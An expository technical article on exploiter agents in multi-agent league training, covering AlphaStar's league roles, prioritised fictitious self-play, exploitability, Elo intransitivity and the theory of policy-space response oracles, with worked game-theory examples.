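# Exploiter agents in league training: how far they find an agent's weaknesses, and which they miss

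## Competitive games, best responses and exploitable weaknesses

League training teaches a game-playing program by matching it against a growing population of opponents, including some, called exploiters, that are trained only to beat it. DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, introduced the method in 2019 with AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. A program that wins nearly all its games may still lose every time to an opponent that uses a particular strategy. Exploiters are meant to find such strategies while the program can still learn from them.

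In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and raise armies. Each player sees only the parts of the map near their own units, and a player who loses every building loses the game. Each player picks one of three races, which have different units and call for different strategies. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues reported in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that AlphaStar reached the top league of human players with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of rated players.

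In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight, and the first to destroy the central building in the other's base wins. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which controlled its heroes with five copies of one neural network. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions in a version of the game limited to 17 of the 117 heroes. It learned by playing against itself and its past versions, without exploiters, which makes it a useful contrast to AlphaStar, though the two systems differ in many other ways.

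### Best responses and exploitability

A policy is the rule by which an agent, the program that plays, chooses its actions. In both systems, the policy is a neural network that takes in the agent's observations so far and outputs a probability for each available action. OpenAI Five's network had about 159 million adjustable parameters, so nobody can predict how it will behave in a new situation by inspecting them.

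Two-player StarCraft II is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. Dota 2 is also zero-sum if each team counts as a single player. We score a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and write $u(\pi', \pi)$ for the average payoff that a policy $\pi'$ earns against a policy $\pi$. The game is symmetric if both sides have the same options, so that $u(\pi', \pi) = -u(\pi, \pi')$. Chess is not quite symmetric, since White moves first, but *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) makes such games symmetric by having each pair play twice, swapping sides.

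A best response to a policy is a policy that does as well against it as any policy can. Against someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, the best response is to play paper every time. Two policies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees at least the value of the game, which is the most a player can secure against the worst possible opponent. The value is 0 in a symmetric game such as rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium policy is to choose each move at random with probability one third. No opponent can beat this policy on average.

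Exploitability is the amount that a best response gains against a policy beyond the value of the game. When the value is 0, the definition in Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, comes down to

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi),$$

where the maximum runs over every policy that an opponent could adopt. A player who always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, the highest there is, since paper wins every game. Suppose the player mixes, with rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. Paper is still the best response. It now wins half the games, loses a quarter and draws the rest, so the exploitability is 0.25. At equal thirds it is 0.

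Nobody can carry out this maximisation in a large game, because it requires a pass through the whole tree of possible games. Timbers and colleagues note that such a pass is barely feasible for the simplest two-player form of Texas hold'em, which has some $10^{14}$ decision points, and infeasible for Go, which has about $10^{170}$. Researchers can instead freeze the agent and train an opponent against it. The opponent's payoff is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, since a true best response would do at least as well. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such an opponent against KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 0.94 on the scale used here. If a trained opponent fails to win,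 however, that does not show the agent is sound, because the training may have missed a weakness.

Exploitability can also be the same for a strong agent and a weak one. Timbers and colleagues give the example of a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play and another program that always resigns, both of which are maximally exploitable. They therefore suggest also considering how hard it is to learn to exploit an agent, for instance how much training the opponent needs. Wang and colleagues do this by reporting how much computation their attack used alongside its win rate.

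### What a rating leaves out

Most reports of an agent's strength give its results against a field of opponents rather than its exploitability, and the two measures can rank players in opposite orders. For example, a rock-paper-scissors tournament might have 100 opponents, of whom 90 always play scissors, five always play rock and five always play paper. A newcomer who always plays rock wins 90 games, draws five and loses five, for an average payoff of 0.85. A newcomer who plays the equilibrium averages 0 against the same field. The fully exploitable player therefore ranks far above the unexploitable one, and will continue to until more of the field switches to paper.

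The Elo system, which chess and many other games use to rate players, has this property built in. It gives each player $i$ a number $r_i$ and predicts that $i$ beats $j$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}},$$

so that a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games in eleven. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, show that the ratings come to rest exactly when each player's predicted total of wins equals the actual total. Which opponents the wins came from drops out of the sum. An agent's rating therefore rises if someone enters more copies of an opponent that it beats. If rock, paper and scissors play only one another, all three get the same rating, and Elo predicts an even chance for games whose result is certain.

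Rock-paper-scissors is the clearest example of a non-transitive game, in which strategies beat each other in a cycle. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues found a similar cycle among three real Go programs. A version of DeepMind's AlphaGo that relied on its value network (which estimates who is winning) beat a version that relied on its policy network (which proposes moves) in 70% of games. The policy-network version beat a program called Zen every time, and Zen beat the value-network version in 60% of games. The programs' Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that long-run ratings in such games depend on how often each pair of players meets.

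An agent's rating is still a good guide to how it will do against ordinary opponents, but it may not predict how the agent will do against someone who studies it and comes back with a plan. AlphaStar earned its Grandmaster rating under an anonymous account, against opponents chosen by the game's matchmaking system. Vinyals and colleagues write that these conditions gave a fair estimate of its strength, but no direct measure of how well it would withstand exploitation under repeated play.

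### Self-play and cycles

An agent needs opponents to learn from, and the easiest opponent to obtain is itself. In self-play, the agent plays against its own current policy and adjusts to win more often. The opponent improves at the same pace, which keeps the games close. Against a fixed and much weaker opponent, the agent would soon win every game and learn nothing more from the results. Self-play has produced superhuman programs in chess and Go.

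Self-play has a drawback, which Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) explain in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. It assumes that a version that beats the last version also beats all the earlier ones, which is false in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that starts with rock learns to play paper, then scissors to beat paper, then rock to beat scissors. Each version beats the one before, but after three steps the agent is back where it began and as exploitable as before. The paper also proves that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part, in which one number per agent determines who wins, and a cyclic part, in which each agent's wins and losses cancel out over all possible opponents. Self-play makes progress on the transitive part but can repeat the same strategies without improving on the cyclic part.

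How much this matters depends on how large the cyclic part is among good players. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, each beating the next, and that StarCraft and Dota contain far longer ones. But the strategies in their proof are weak, and no human would play them to win. They hypothesize that cycles shrink as skill rises, giving a game's strategies the shape of a spinning top, wide at medium skill and narrow at the highest. If they are right, most cycles are among strategies weaker than a strong agent's.

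The attack on KataGo fits this picture poorly. KataGo beats human professionals but loses to the opponent that Wang and colleagues trained, which itself loses to amateurs. In the simplified model that Czarnecki and colleagues use for their theorems, strategies fall into layers, and everything in a higher layer beats everything in a lower one. A cycle can then only occur within a single layer, which would put KataGo in the same layer as an amateur. The tip of the top may still be narrow, but KataGo is not there.

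Fictitious play is the classical remedy for cycling. The learner computes a best response to the average of all the policies so far, rather than to the opponent's latest policy. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that starts with rock plays paper next, and paper is also the best response to an even record of rock and paper. After one rock and two papers, scissors does as well as paper against the record. If the learner switches at each such tie, then after twelve rounds it has played rock four times, paper five times and scissors three times, and the exploitability of that average is one twelfth. With more rounds, the shares approach a third each. Brown proposed the procedure in 1951, and Robinson soon proved that the average converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) points out that the number of rounds needed can grow exponentially.

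For games too large to solve exactly, researchers use fictitious self-play. The agent trains by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with wins as the reward) against a mixture of all its past versions. It learns an approximate best response to them, and it cannot simply forget how to beat rock, because rock stays among its opponents. The guarantee applies to the mixture and does not cover the newest agent entered in a match alone. In the example above, the learner plays a single fixed move in every round, so each individual policy is fully exploitable and only the average over rounds is safe.

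AlphaStar's league builds on fictitious self-play. It changes how often agents face each past opponent and adds two kinds of exploiters alongside the main agents, which are meant for final use. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a related but more general algorithm that repeatedly computes an approximate best response to a mixture of the population's policies and adds it to the population.

### Exploits and weaknesses

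An exploit is a specific way of playing that reliably beats an agent. A weakness is the fault in the agent that an exploit uses, and several exploits can use the same weakness.

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The Go program KataGo misjudges groups that form a closed ring. An opponent can lead it into building a ring around a few stones and then surround the ring, and KataGo does not detect the danger until the whole ring is lost. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to fix this by training KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. KataGo learned to beat each attacker it had trained against, but every attacker still used a ring, varying its size, its position and above all the stones inside it. The experiment therefore produced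 about nine exploits of the same weakness.

The same researchers trained an attacker against another version of KataGo, and it won in a quite different way. It set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones for nothing and then could not take a stone back, because the rules forbid a move that repeats an earlier position. This attacker added one exploit to those already found and raised the number of known weaknesses from one to two.

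How to count weaknesses is partly a matter of judgement. A human player would defend against all the rings in nearly the same way, so by human standards they expose a single fault. KataGo's network learned to cope with some rings but kept losing to others, so someone looking only at the network could fairly count several similar faults. The human standard is still better for judging variety, because it distinguishes an attacker that has found a new kind of mistake from one that has only varied the ring.

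A league that produces hundreds of successful exploiters may therefore have found hundreds of different weaknesses in its main agents, or the same few many times. How varied are the weaknesses that exploiters find? Wang and colleagues observe that training tends to remove the exploits that are easy to discover. Why, then, do strong agents still have weaknesses that a new opponent, or even a human, can use to beat them?

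## How AlphaStar's league trains and uses exploiters

AlphaStar's league trained twelve agents at the same time for 44 days. Each of the three StarCraft II races had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The main agents trained to beat every player in the league, and only they went on to play humans. The main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents, while the league exploiters looked for strategies that beat the whole league. Each agent trained on 32 of Google's machine-learning chips, so the nine exploiters used three quarters of the computation.

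DeepMind's October 2019 blog post *AlphaStar* explains the use of exploiters by comparing them to human training partners. A player who wants to improve may ask friends to practise particular strategies against them. The friends try to expose the player's flaws, not to beat every possible opponent. Similarly, a main exploiter succeeds if its strategy beats the main agents, even if that strategy loses to everyone else and would be useless to a main agent.

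The league holds many more players than the twelve that are learning, because from time to time an agent adds a snapshot, a frozen copy of itself that stays available as an opponent. Vinyals and colleagues report that training had created almost 900 players by the end. A program called the coordinator keeps a table of estimated win rates between players and picks an opponent whenever an agent needs a match. Each agent had 16,000 matches running at once, and Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, calculate a total of 192,000 across the league.

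*AlphaStar* (2019), a DeepMind blog post from January of that year, describes an earlier league with different rules. That league ran for 14 days and covered only one race, Protoss. New agents branched from existing ones, and each had its own objective, such as beating one specific competitor or winning while building more of a certain unit. The league produced the agents that beat two professional players in December 2018. The three fixed roles belong to the later league, which produced the Grandmaster agents.

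### Starting from human games

All twelve agents began as copies of networks that imitate human players. DeepMind trained one network per race on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. This training raised the probability that the network gave to the human's action at each point in a game. DeepMind then trained the networks further on 16,000 games that highly rated players had won. Before any league training, the resulting agents ranked above 84% of human players on average.

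Learning from scratch would have had almost no chance of working, because an agent has about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions before it learns whether it has won. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that already fights well with ground units. To benefit from aircraft, it would have to construct things in a long, exact sequence and then fly the aircraft skilfully. Clumsy attempts lose games, so trial and error would teach it to avoid aircraft. An agent that has copied humans can already build and use every unit in the game.

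The league then improves these policies by reinforcement learning. The reward is the result of the game, with nothing extra for good play along the way. To judge individual actions, the agent learns to estimate how the game will end from any position. Training makes an action more likely if it leads to a better result than estimated, and less likely if it leads to a worse one. During training only, the estimate also uses what the opponent can see, which makes it more accurate.

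One of AlphaStar's learning rules, the upgoing policy update, keeps later mistakes from counting against earlier good actions. It credits an action with what follows only while the agent's subsequent actions turn out at least as well as expected. When one turns out worse, the rule replaces the actual result from that point on with an estimate of the expected result. A promising attack can therefore become more likely even if the agent later loses the game through an unrelated mistake.

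Reinforcement learning alone would soon narrow each agent's play to the few strategies that are easiest to improve. To counter this, DeepMind penalised every agent throughout training for departing from the policy trained on human games. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, which measures how much their action probabilities differ. An agent can still depart from human play, but only where the extra wins outweigh the penalty. The penalty applies to exploiters too, so it also affects which exploits they are likely to find.

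The main agents had another incentive to keep their play varied. DeepMind summarised the player's strategy in each recorded human game as the first 20 buildings and units in order, plus a list of everything the player built or researched. In some training games, a main agent received a randomly chosen summary and earned a bonus for following it. One bonus depended on how many changes would turn the agent's build order into the human's, and another on how many entries differed between the agent's list and the human's. Each bonus was active in a quarter of cases. The main agents therefore kept practising openings they might otherwise have dropped, and kept meeting those openings when they played each other. In matches against humans, they chose their own strategies.

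### Prioritised fictitious self-play

Ordinary fictitious self-play draws past opponents with equal probability. In a long-running league, this wastes many games on opponents that the agent beats almost every time. Prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP) draws opponents according to how often the agent beats them. If agent $A$ beats player $B$ with probability $x_B$, then it meets $B$ with probability

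$$P(B) = \frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_{C} f(x_C)},$$

where the sum runs over all the players from which the opponent can come. The function $f$ sets the priorities, and AlphaStar uses two versions:

$$f_{\text{hard}}(x) = (1-x)^p \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_{\text{var}}(x) = x(1-x).$$

Suppose an agent has three opponents, which it beats in 90%, 50% and 10% of games. With $p = 2$, $f_{\text{hard}}$ gives them weights of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81. Dividing by the total of 1.07 gives probabilities of about 1%, 23% and 76%, so the agent plays about three quarters of its games against the opponent that usually beats it. With $f_{\text{var}}$, the weights are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09 and the probabilities are about 21%, 58% and 21%, so the agent plays most of its games against the opponent of equal strength.

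The exponent $p$ controls how strongly $f_{\text{hard}}$ favours hard opponents. With $p = 1$, the probabilities in the example would be 7%, 33% and 60%. *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a small-scale version of the system, rebuilt from DeepMind's paper and pseudocode, whose main agents use $p = 2$. The *ding.league.algorithm* code in the open-source library DI-engine also uses $p = 2$.

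Main agents use $f_{\text{hard}}$ because they must be able to beat every opponent. An agent that draws opponents with equal probability learns to maximise its average win rate, which it can do while always losing to one rare strategy. With $f_{\text{hard}}$, the agent plays more games against the opponents that beat it, until it learns to beat them. Vinyals and colleagues describe this as a smooth approximation to maximising the agent's result against its hardest opponent. They report that league exploiters also use PFSP with this default weighting, although Liu and colleagues give them a different one, called "linear capped".

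Main exploiters use $f_{\text{var}}$ when they play past opponents. An exploiter that loses every game has little to learn from, because it gets the same result whatever it tries. Since $f_{\text{var}}$ is zero for opponents that always win or always lose, it selects opponents that the exploiter sometimes beats. Main agents also switch to $f_{\text{var}}$ when they are struggling. In DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, a main agent that wins no more than about 30% of its games against another current main agent instead plays past snapshots of that opponent, chosen using $f_{\text{var}}$.

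### The three roles

The roles differ in their opponents, in when they add a snapshot to the league, and in whether they reset afterwards. A reset returns an agent to the policy trained on human games, so what it learned in the league remains only in its snapshots. The rules measure training in steps, where one step is one decision by the agent.

| Role | Adds a snapshot | Reset after adding one |
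|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | On beating all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Always |
| League exploiter | On beating every player in the league in more than 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | With 25% probability |

Main agents play 35% of their games in ordinary self-play against the current main agents, including themselves. Another 50% are PFSP games against all past players in the league, including exploiters. The remaining 15% are PFSP games against past main agents that the agent used to beat but no longer can, and against past main exploiters. DI-engine's version first checks for a past main exploiter that wins more than about 70% of games against the agent, and considers past main agents only if it finds none. If neither group contains a strong enough opponent, the 15% goes to self-play,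 which then makes up half of all games.

Main exploiters play the current main agents, which after a month of league training are far stronger than a newly reset exploiter. The exploiter starts from a policy trained on human games, so Vinyals and colleagues give it easier opponents at first. While its chance of winning is below 20%, it plays half of its games against past snapshots of the main agents, chosen with $f_{\text{var}}$. As it improves, it moves on to stronger snapshots and finally to the current agents. Liu and colleagues use a threshold of 10% instead, and below it the exploiter plays only past snapshots.

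League exploiters train only against frozen players, which include snapshots of main agents from every stage of training and snapshots of other exploiters. A league exploiter therefore needs a strategy that beats earlier versions of the main agents as well as the latest ones. Its purpose is to find what Vinyals and colleagues call global blind spots, strategies that no player in the league can beat. Such a strategy may have weaknesses of its own, and no main exploiter trains against league exploiters to find them.

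The resets are meant to make exploiters more varied. A main exploiter that kept its policy after a success would probably keep refining the same attack. Starting again from human play, against main agents that have since changed, gives it a chance to find a different one. League exploiters get longer to develop a strategy, because they have a 25% chance of a reset at each snapshot and so go through four snapshots on average before starting again.

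These limits leave a main exploiter little time. The paper's chart of main agents shows snapshot 40 joining the league on day 20, which works out to one every 12 hours, or 4 billion steps a day. A main exploiter therefore has about one day to get from the policy trained on human games to beating all three main agents, which may have been training for weeks. It can succeed because it needs only one plan that they handle badly and does not have to match them across the whole game.

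### One exploit from discovery to repair

An invented example shows how the parts work together. It is modelled on the fast Dark Templar attacks that DeepMind saw early in the 14-day league. Dark Templars are Protoss soldiers that stay invisible unless the opponent has a unit or building that detects them. Suppose that two weeks into training, all three main agents habitually build their detectors late.

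A Protoss main exploiter has just been reset and wins 5% of its games against the current main agents. Half of its games are therefore against their past snapshots, mostly ones it beats about half the time. In a few games it builds Dark Templars early, because some of the humans it learned from did so. It wins more of these games than usual, and training makes the actions that led to the wins more likely. The exploiter starts to build Dark Templars in most games, then builds them earlier and learns to send them straight for the opponent's workers. Soon it wins more than 20% of its games against the current main agents and plays only them. After 3 billion steps, it beats each of the three main agents in more than 70% of games. The coordinator adds a frozen copy to the league and resets the exploiter.

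The main agents have not yet learned anything from the attack, because they train only against each other and frozen players. The snapshot lets them train against the exploit. Suppose the league already has 300 other players, including 39 past main exploiters, and the Terran main agent beats each of the 300 in 90% of games but beats the new snapshot in only 10%. If the agent drew its opponents with equal probability, it would play the snapshot in one game out of 301 on average. Learning to beat it 90% of the time would raise the agent's average win rate by less than a third of a percentage point.

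PFSP makes the agent play the snapshot much more often. With $p = 2$, the snapshot has a weight of 0.81, and the other 300 players have a weight of 0.01 each, or 3 together. The snapshot takes up 21% of the PFSP games against the whole league, or about 11% of all the agent's games. It is also eligible for the 15% of games reserved for past main exploiters and forgotten main agents. Among the 40 past main exploiters, it gets two thirds of those games, adding another 10% of the total. The Terran agent now meets the Dark Templar attack in about a fifth of its games.

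The agent happens to build a detector early in some of these games, and it wins more of those. It then builds early detectors more often, and its win rate against the snapshot climbs. When the win rate reaches 50%, the snapshot's weight falls from 0.81 to 0.25. When it reaches 90%, the snapshot is again one opponent among 301. The snapshot stays in the league, so if the agent later stops building early detectors and starts losing to it again, the coordinator's table will record the losses and the snapshot's weight will rise.

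The agent has now repaired something, but we can't tell from the league how much. It may have learned to prepare for Dark Templars whenever an opponent could be making them, or only to have one detector beside its workers at the minute when this snapshot attacks. In the second case, the next exploiter could win by attacking two minutes later or somewhere else, and the league would then hold two exploits of the same weakness.

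### Exploiters that join because time runs out

In the invented example, the exploiter is added to the league because it wins. An exploiter that finds no weakness is also added once it reaches its step limit, as the order of the checks in DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.player* shows. The program never adds a snapshot of an agent that has trained for less than a minimum amount. At twice that amount, it adds one regardless of the agent's win rate. Between the two, it adds one only if the agent beats every required opponent often enough.

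Vinyals and colleagues do not report how many exploiters joined the league by winning and how many by reaching their time limits, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. At 4 billion steps a day, the three main agents add six snapshots a day. If the exploiters always ran to their limits, the six league exploiters would add twelve a day and the three main exploiters three, for a total of 21 a day, or about 920 over 44 days. The league created almost 900 players. Many early wins would have pushed the total well above 920, because an exploiter that wins early adds its snapshot and begins its next attempt sooner. This suggests that most exploiters joined at or close to their time limits, though the estimate assumes that all twelve agents trained at the same steady speed, which may not be quite true.

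This does not mean that most exploiters failed. The condition for joining early is hard to meet, and for league exploiters it gets harder as the league grows, since a single opponent that they beat in only 65% of games is enough to stop them from joining early. A main exploiter might beat the Zerg main agent every time and still reach its limit because it didn't beat the Terran agent often enough. Its snapshot would then be a valuable opponent for the Zerg agent. Snapshots that every main agent beats easily do little harm, because PFSP gives them little weight.

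The number of players in the league does not show how many weaknesses the exploiters found. An exploiter that was added because it timed out may have found only a partial exploit, or none, in the short time it had. An exploiter that reached a 70% win rate did find an exploit, at least against the main agents as they were at the time. But the coordinator checks only win rates and does not compare the winning strategy with earlier ones, so the exploiter may have used a weakness that others had already found.

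## What the theory of repeated best responses guarantees

A league's record shows which exploiters succeeded, but not which weaknesses they all missed. The mathematical theory of the general method, in which a learner keeps adding best responses to a population, gives conditions under which no weakness remains at the end. AlphaStar's league does not meet these conditions, and the theory helps explain what can go wrong as a result.

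### The double oracle algorithm

The theory starts from a robotics problem in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003), in which a robot has to cross a building while an opponent tries to observe it with hidden sensors. The paper treats this as a zero-sum game where the robot chooses a path and the opponent chooses where to put the sensors. The robot is penalised for the distance it travels and for passing through watched areas. Both sides have to randomise, because each could exploit a predictable choice by the other.

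The full game is very large because it has one row for every path and one column for every sensor placement. But a standard route-finding program can quickly find the best path against any given mixture of placements. A procedure that returns a best response is called an oracle, and the double oracle algorithm uses one for each player.

The algorithm starts with a single path and a single placement. It finds an equilibrium of the game restricted to the options collected so far, which gives a mixture for each player. Each oracle then searches the full game for a best response to the other player's mixture, and the algorithm adds both responses to the restricted game. It stops when neither oracle returns anything new.

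When the algorithm stops, the players' mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game. If a player's best response is already in the restricted game, the player gains nothing by switching to it, because the mixtures are in equilibrium there. No other option in the full game does better than the best response, so the player can't gain by switching to any of those either. The algorithm must eventually stop, because each round before the last adds at least one option and there are finitely many to add.

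In practice, McMahan and colleagues' algorithm can stop long before it has added every strategy. In a test with 328 possible sensor placements, it finished after 47 rounds and took 8.4 seconds, compared with 104 seconds for solving the whole game at once.

### From paths to policies

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced PSRO, which applies the same idea to games too complex for an exact oracle. The options are now whole policies, and reinforcement learning takes the place of the oracle. In a symmetric game, one population can serve both sides, and the loop has four steps:

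1. Play the policies in the population against each other and record their average payoffs in a table.
2. Find an equilibrium of the game restricted to that table, which gives a mixture of the policies.
3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn from the mixture, to approximate a best response.
4. Add the new policy to the population and go back to step 1.

If $\sigma$ is the mixture from step 2, the new policy is trying to achieve

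$$\max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \sigma),$$

which is the exploitability of $\sigma$. Each new policy is therefore an exploiter of the current mixture. With perfect training, the loop would measure its own exploitability in every round and stop when it reached zero. The table is expensive to fill in, because each new policy has to play all the others, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these games as the method's main computing cost.

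Step 2 can also use a mixture that is not an equilibrium. If the mixture puts all its weight on the newest policy, each new policy learns only to beat the one before it, which leads to the same cycles as self-play. Equal weights on all past policies give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give the double oracle algorithm.

A drawback of equilibrium weights is that they are often zero for most of the population. If the population contains only rock and paper, for example, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, and the best response, scissors, loses to rock. In a larger game, a policy trained against these weights may never learn to handle situations that only zero-weight policies create. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every policy a small minimum probability.

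### What the guarantee requires

With equilibrium weights, PSRO has the double oracle guarantee that the final mixture has zero exploitability. This requires a finite, two-player zero-sum game, accurate payoffs in the table, exact best responses, and enough rounds that no response gains anything. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) notes that the guarantee fails outside two-player zero-sum games.

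A game in which each player makes a limited number of moves, with a limited choice each time, has finitely many deterministic strategies, but the number can be enormous. Czarnecki and colleagues calculate that even tic-tac-toe has more than $10^{567}$ strategies that behave differently. With that many strategies, a guarantee that the loop ends once it has added them all is of no practical use.

The loop usually needs far fewer, as the robot example shows, but nobody can guarantee this in advance. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) study rules that choose the mixture using only the payoffs among policies already in the population. They prove that for every such rule and every number $N$, there is a game with $N$ strategies in which the loop either adds all of them or never reaches an equilibrium. A rule that could use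 the whole payoff table would solve some of these games quickly. For instance, if the equilibrium uses only three of 100 strategies, such a rule could finish within five rounds.

Exact best responses are the hardest condition to meet. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) points out that reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to find a good response, especially in complex tasks. A small shortfall would do little harm. If the new policy gains $g$ against the mixture, and a true best response would gain at most $\varepsilon$ more, the mixture's exploitability is at most $g + \varepsilon$. But in a large game nobody knows $\varepsilon$, because finding it would require the true best response.

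*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) notes that PSRO still converges as long as it keeps adding new policies for each player, even if they are not best responses. In a finite game, it would eventually add every strategy. But a loop that relies on adding them all will not finish in a large game.

### An example with a missing move

Rock-paper-scissors shows how the loop works and how it can fail. If the population starts with only rock, the best response is paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play paper every time, so the best response is then scissors. Once the population has all three moves, the equilibrium is to play each one a third of the time. No response gains anything against that mix, so the loop stops.

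Now suppose the game has a fourth move, T, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. Against the mixture of one third each, T wins two thirds of the time and loses one third, for an average gain of 1/3. An exact oracle will find it:

| Population | Equilibrium mixture | Best response | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | T | 1/3 |
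| Rock, paper, scissors, T | Paper, scissors and T, one third each | Nothing gains | 0 |

In the first round, T does as well as paper, and the table shows the case where the oracle picks paper. If the oracle picked T instead, the loop would add paper and then scissors, and end at the same mixture.

If the oracle never proposes T, the process stops at the third row with a measured exploitability of zero, although the true value is 1/3. The payoff table doesn't show the error, because the result looks the same as in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where stopping would be correct.

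A learner could easily miss a strategy like T in a real game. If T wins only when played well, a learner that relies on trial and error will learn to avoid it, as it would with aircraft in StarCraft II.

Once T is in the population, rock drops out of the equilibrium, because T does at least as well as rock against every move and better against two of them. The earlier mixture's weakness was playing rock a third of the time, and adding T both exposes that weakness and provides the replacement for rock.

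### Why exploitability can rise along the way

Researchers usually stop PSRO while some response can still gain against the mixture. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022) show in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that the mixture at that point can be worse than the one the loop started with.

Their example is a game with three strategies, which we can call A, B and C. B beats A by 1 point, C beats B by 2 points, and A and C draw. If the population contains only A, its exploitability is 1, because B beats it by 1. The loop adds B. Between A and B, the equilibrium is to play B every time, and C beats that by 2. Exploitability has therefore doubled after a correct best response. It falls to zero in the next round, when the loop adds C. (McAleer and colleagues add up the figures for both players, so theirs are twice as large.)

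The rise occurs because the restricted equilibrium is computed only against opponents already in the population, and no strategy there beats B until C is added. McAleer and colleagues also construct a game with nine strategies in which exploitability rises in every round except the last. A training run can therefore correct one weakness by adopting a strategy that has a worse weakness.

Their remedy is to choose the mixture differently. The player may still use only policies in the population, but the method assumes that the opponent can play anything in the full game. If $\Pi_t$ is the population in round $t$, the method picks the mixture that achieves

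$$\min_{\sigma \text{ over } \Pi_t} \; \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \sigma),$$

where $\pi'$ ranges over all policies. This is the least exploitable mixture that the population allows. Exploitability cannot rise from one round to the next, because the old mixture is still available after the population grows.

With A and B in the population, the least exploitable mixture is A two thirds of the time and B one third. B and C each gain 2/3 against it, so exploitability falls from 1 to 2/3. Because B and C tie, the oracle could return B, which is already in the population, and the method would then be stuck at 2/3. McAleer and colleagues therefore require the oracle to return a new best response whenever one exists. They acknowledge that this could be difficult when the oracle is a learning algorithm, and suggest rewarding it for being different.

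Finding the least exploitable mixture exactly would require solving a game in which the opponent can use any strategy. Anytime PSRO, the version for large games, approximates this mixture by training a single opponent against it while the mixture adapts to that opponent. At each update, policies that do well against the opponent gain weight. The opponent is never fully trained, so this version lacks the exact guarantee. If the opponent doesn't find C, the mixture will not guard against it.

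The approximation still worked better than PSRO in several tests. In a small game with continuous actions, PSRO's exploitability rose repeatedly and took about five million games to fall back to the level of a random starting policy. Anytime PSRO's exploitability rarely rose and stayed lower throughout. McAleer and colleagues estimated these figures by training new opponents from scratch, so the true values could be higher. When both methods used a simple learning algorithm as the oracle in Leduc poker, a small card game, they ended with far higher exploitability than a specialised poker algorithm would reach.

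Zhang and colleagues' 2026 method trains several candidate responses and adds the one estimated to leave the population least exploitable.

### How large a population must be

A learner can also cycle between strategies if its population is too small to hold the ones it has already beaten. Czarnecki and colleagues calculate a population size sufficient to prevent this in their layered spinning-top model, in which higher layers always beat lower ones and the layers narrow above medium skill.

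The procedure keeps a population of fixed size. At each step, the learner finds a strategy that beats every member and replaces one of them with it. If the strongest member is already in the part where layers narrow toward the top, the learner provably reaches the top as long as the population is at least as large as that member's layer. If every member is below the widest layer, the guarantee requires a population at least as large as the widest layer.

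A new strategy that beats every member of the population cannot come from a layer below the strongest member's. It can come from the same layer only a limited number of times, because once the population contains the whole layer, any strategy from that layer would have to beat itself, which is impossible. The next strategy must then come from a higher layer. The layers above are narrower, so a population of the same size is large enough for them too.

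Suppose the lower layer is rock, paper and scissors, and the upper layer is a single move that beats all three. A population of one can cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever. With all three in the population, only the upper-layer move beats every member. Two would be enough here, since nothing in the lower layer beats both rock and paper. The theorem gives a sufficient population size, which may be larger than necessary.

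Czarnecki and colleagues tested the idea on about 1,000 sampled programs for each of several real games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on tiny boards. Their learner replaced the oldest member of its population with the weakest program that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size the learner reached the strongest programs in almost every case. In an artificial game made entirely of cycles, no population was large enough.

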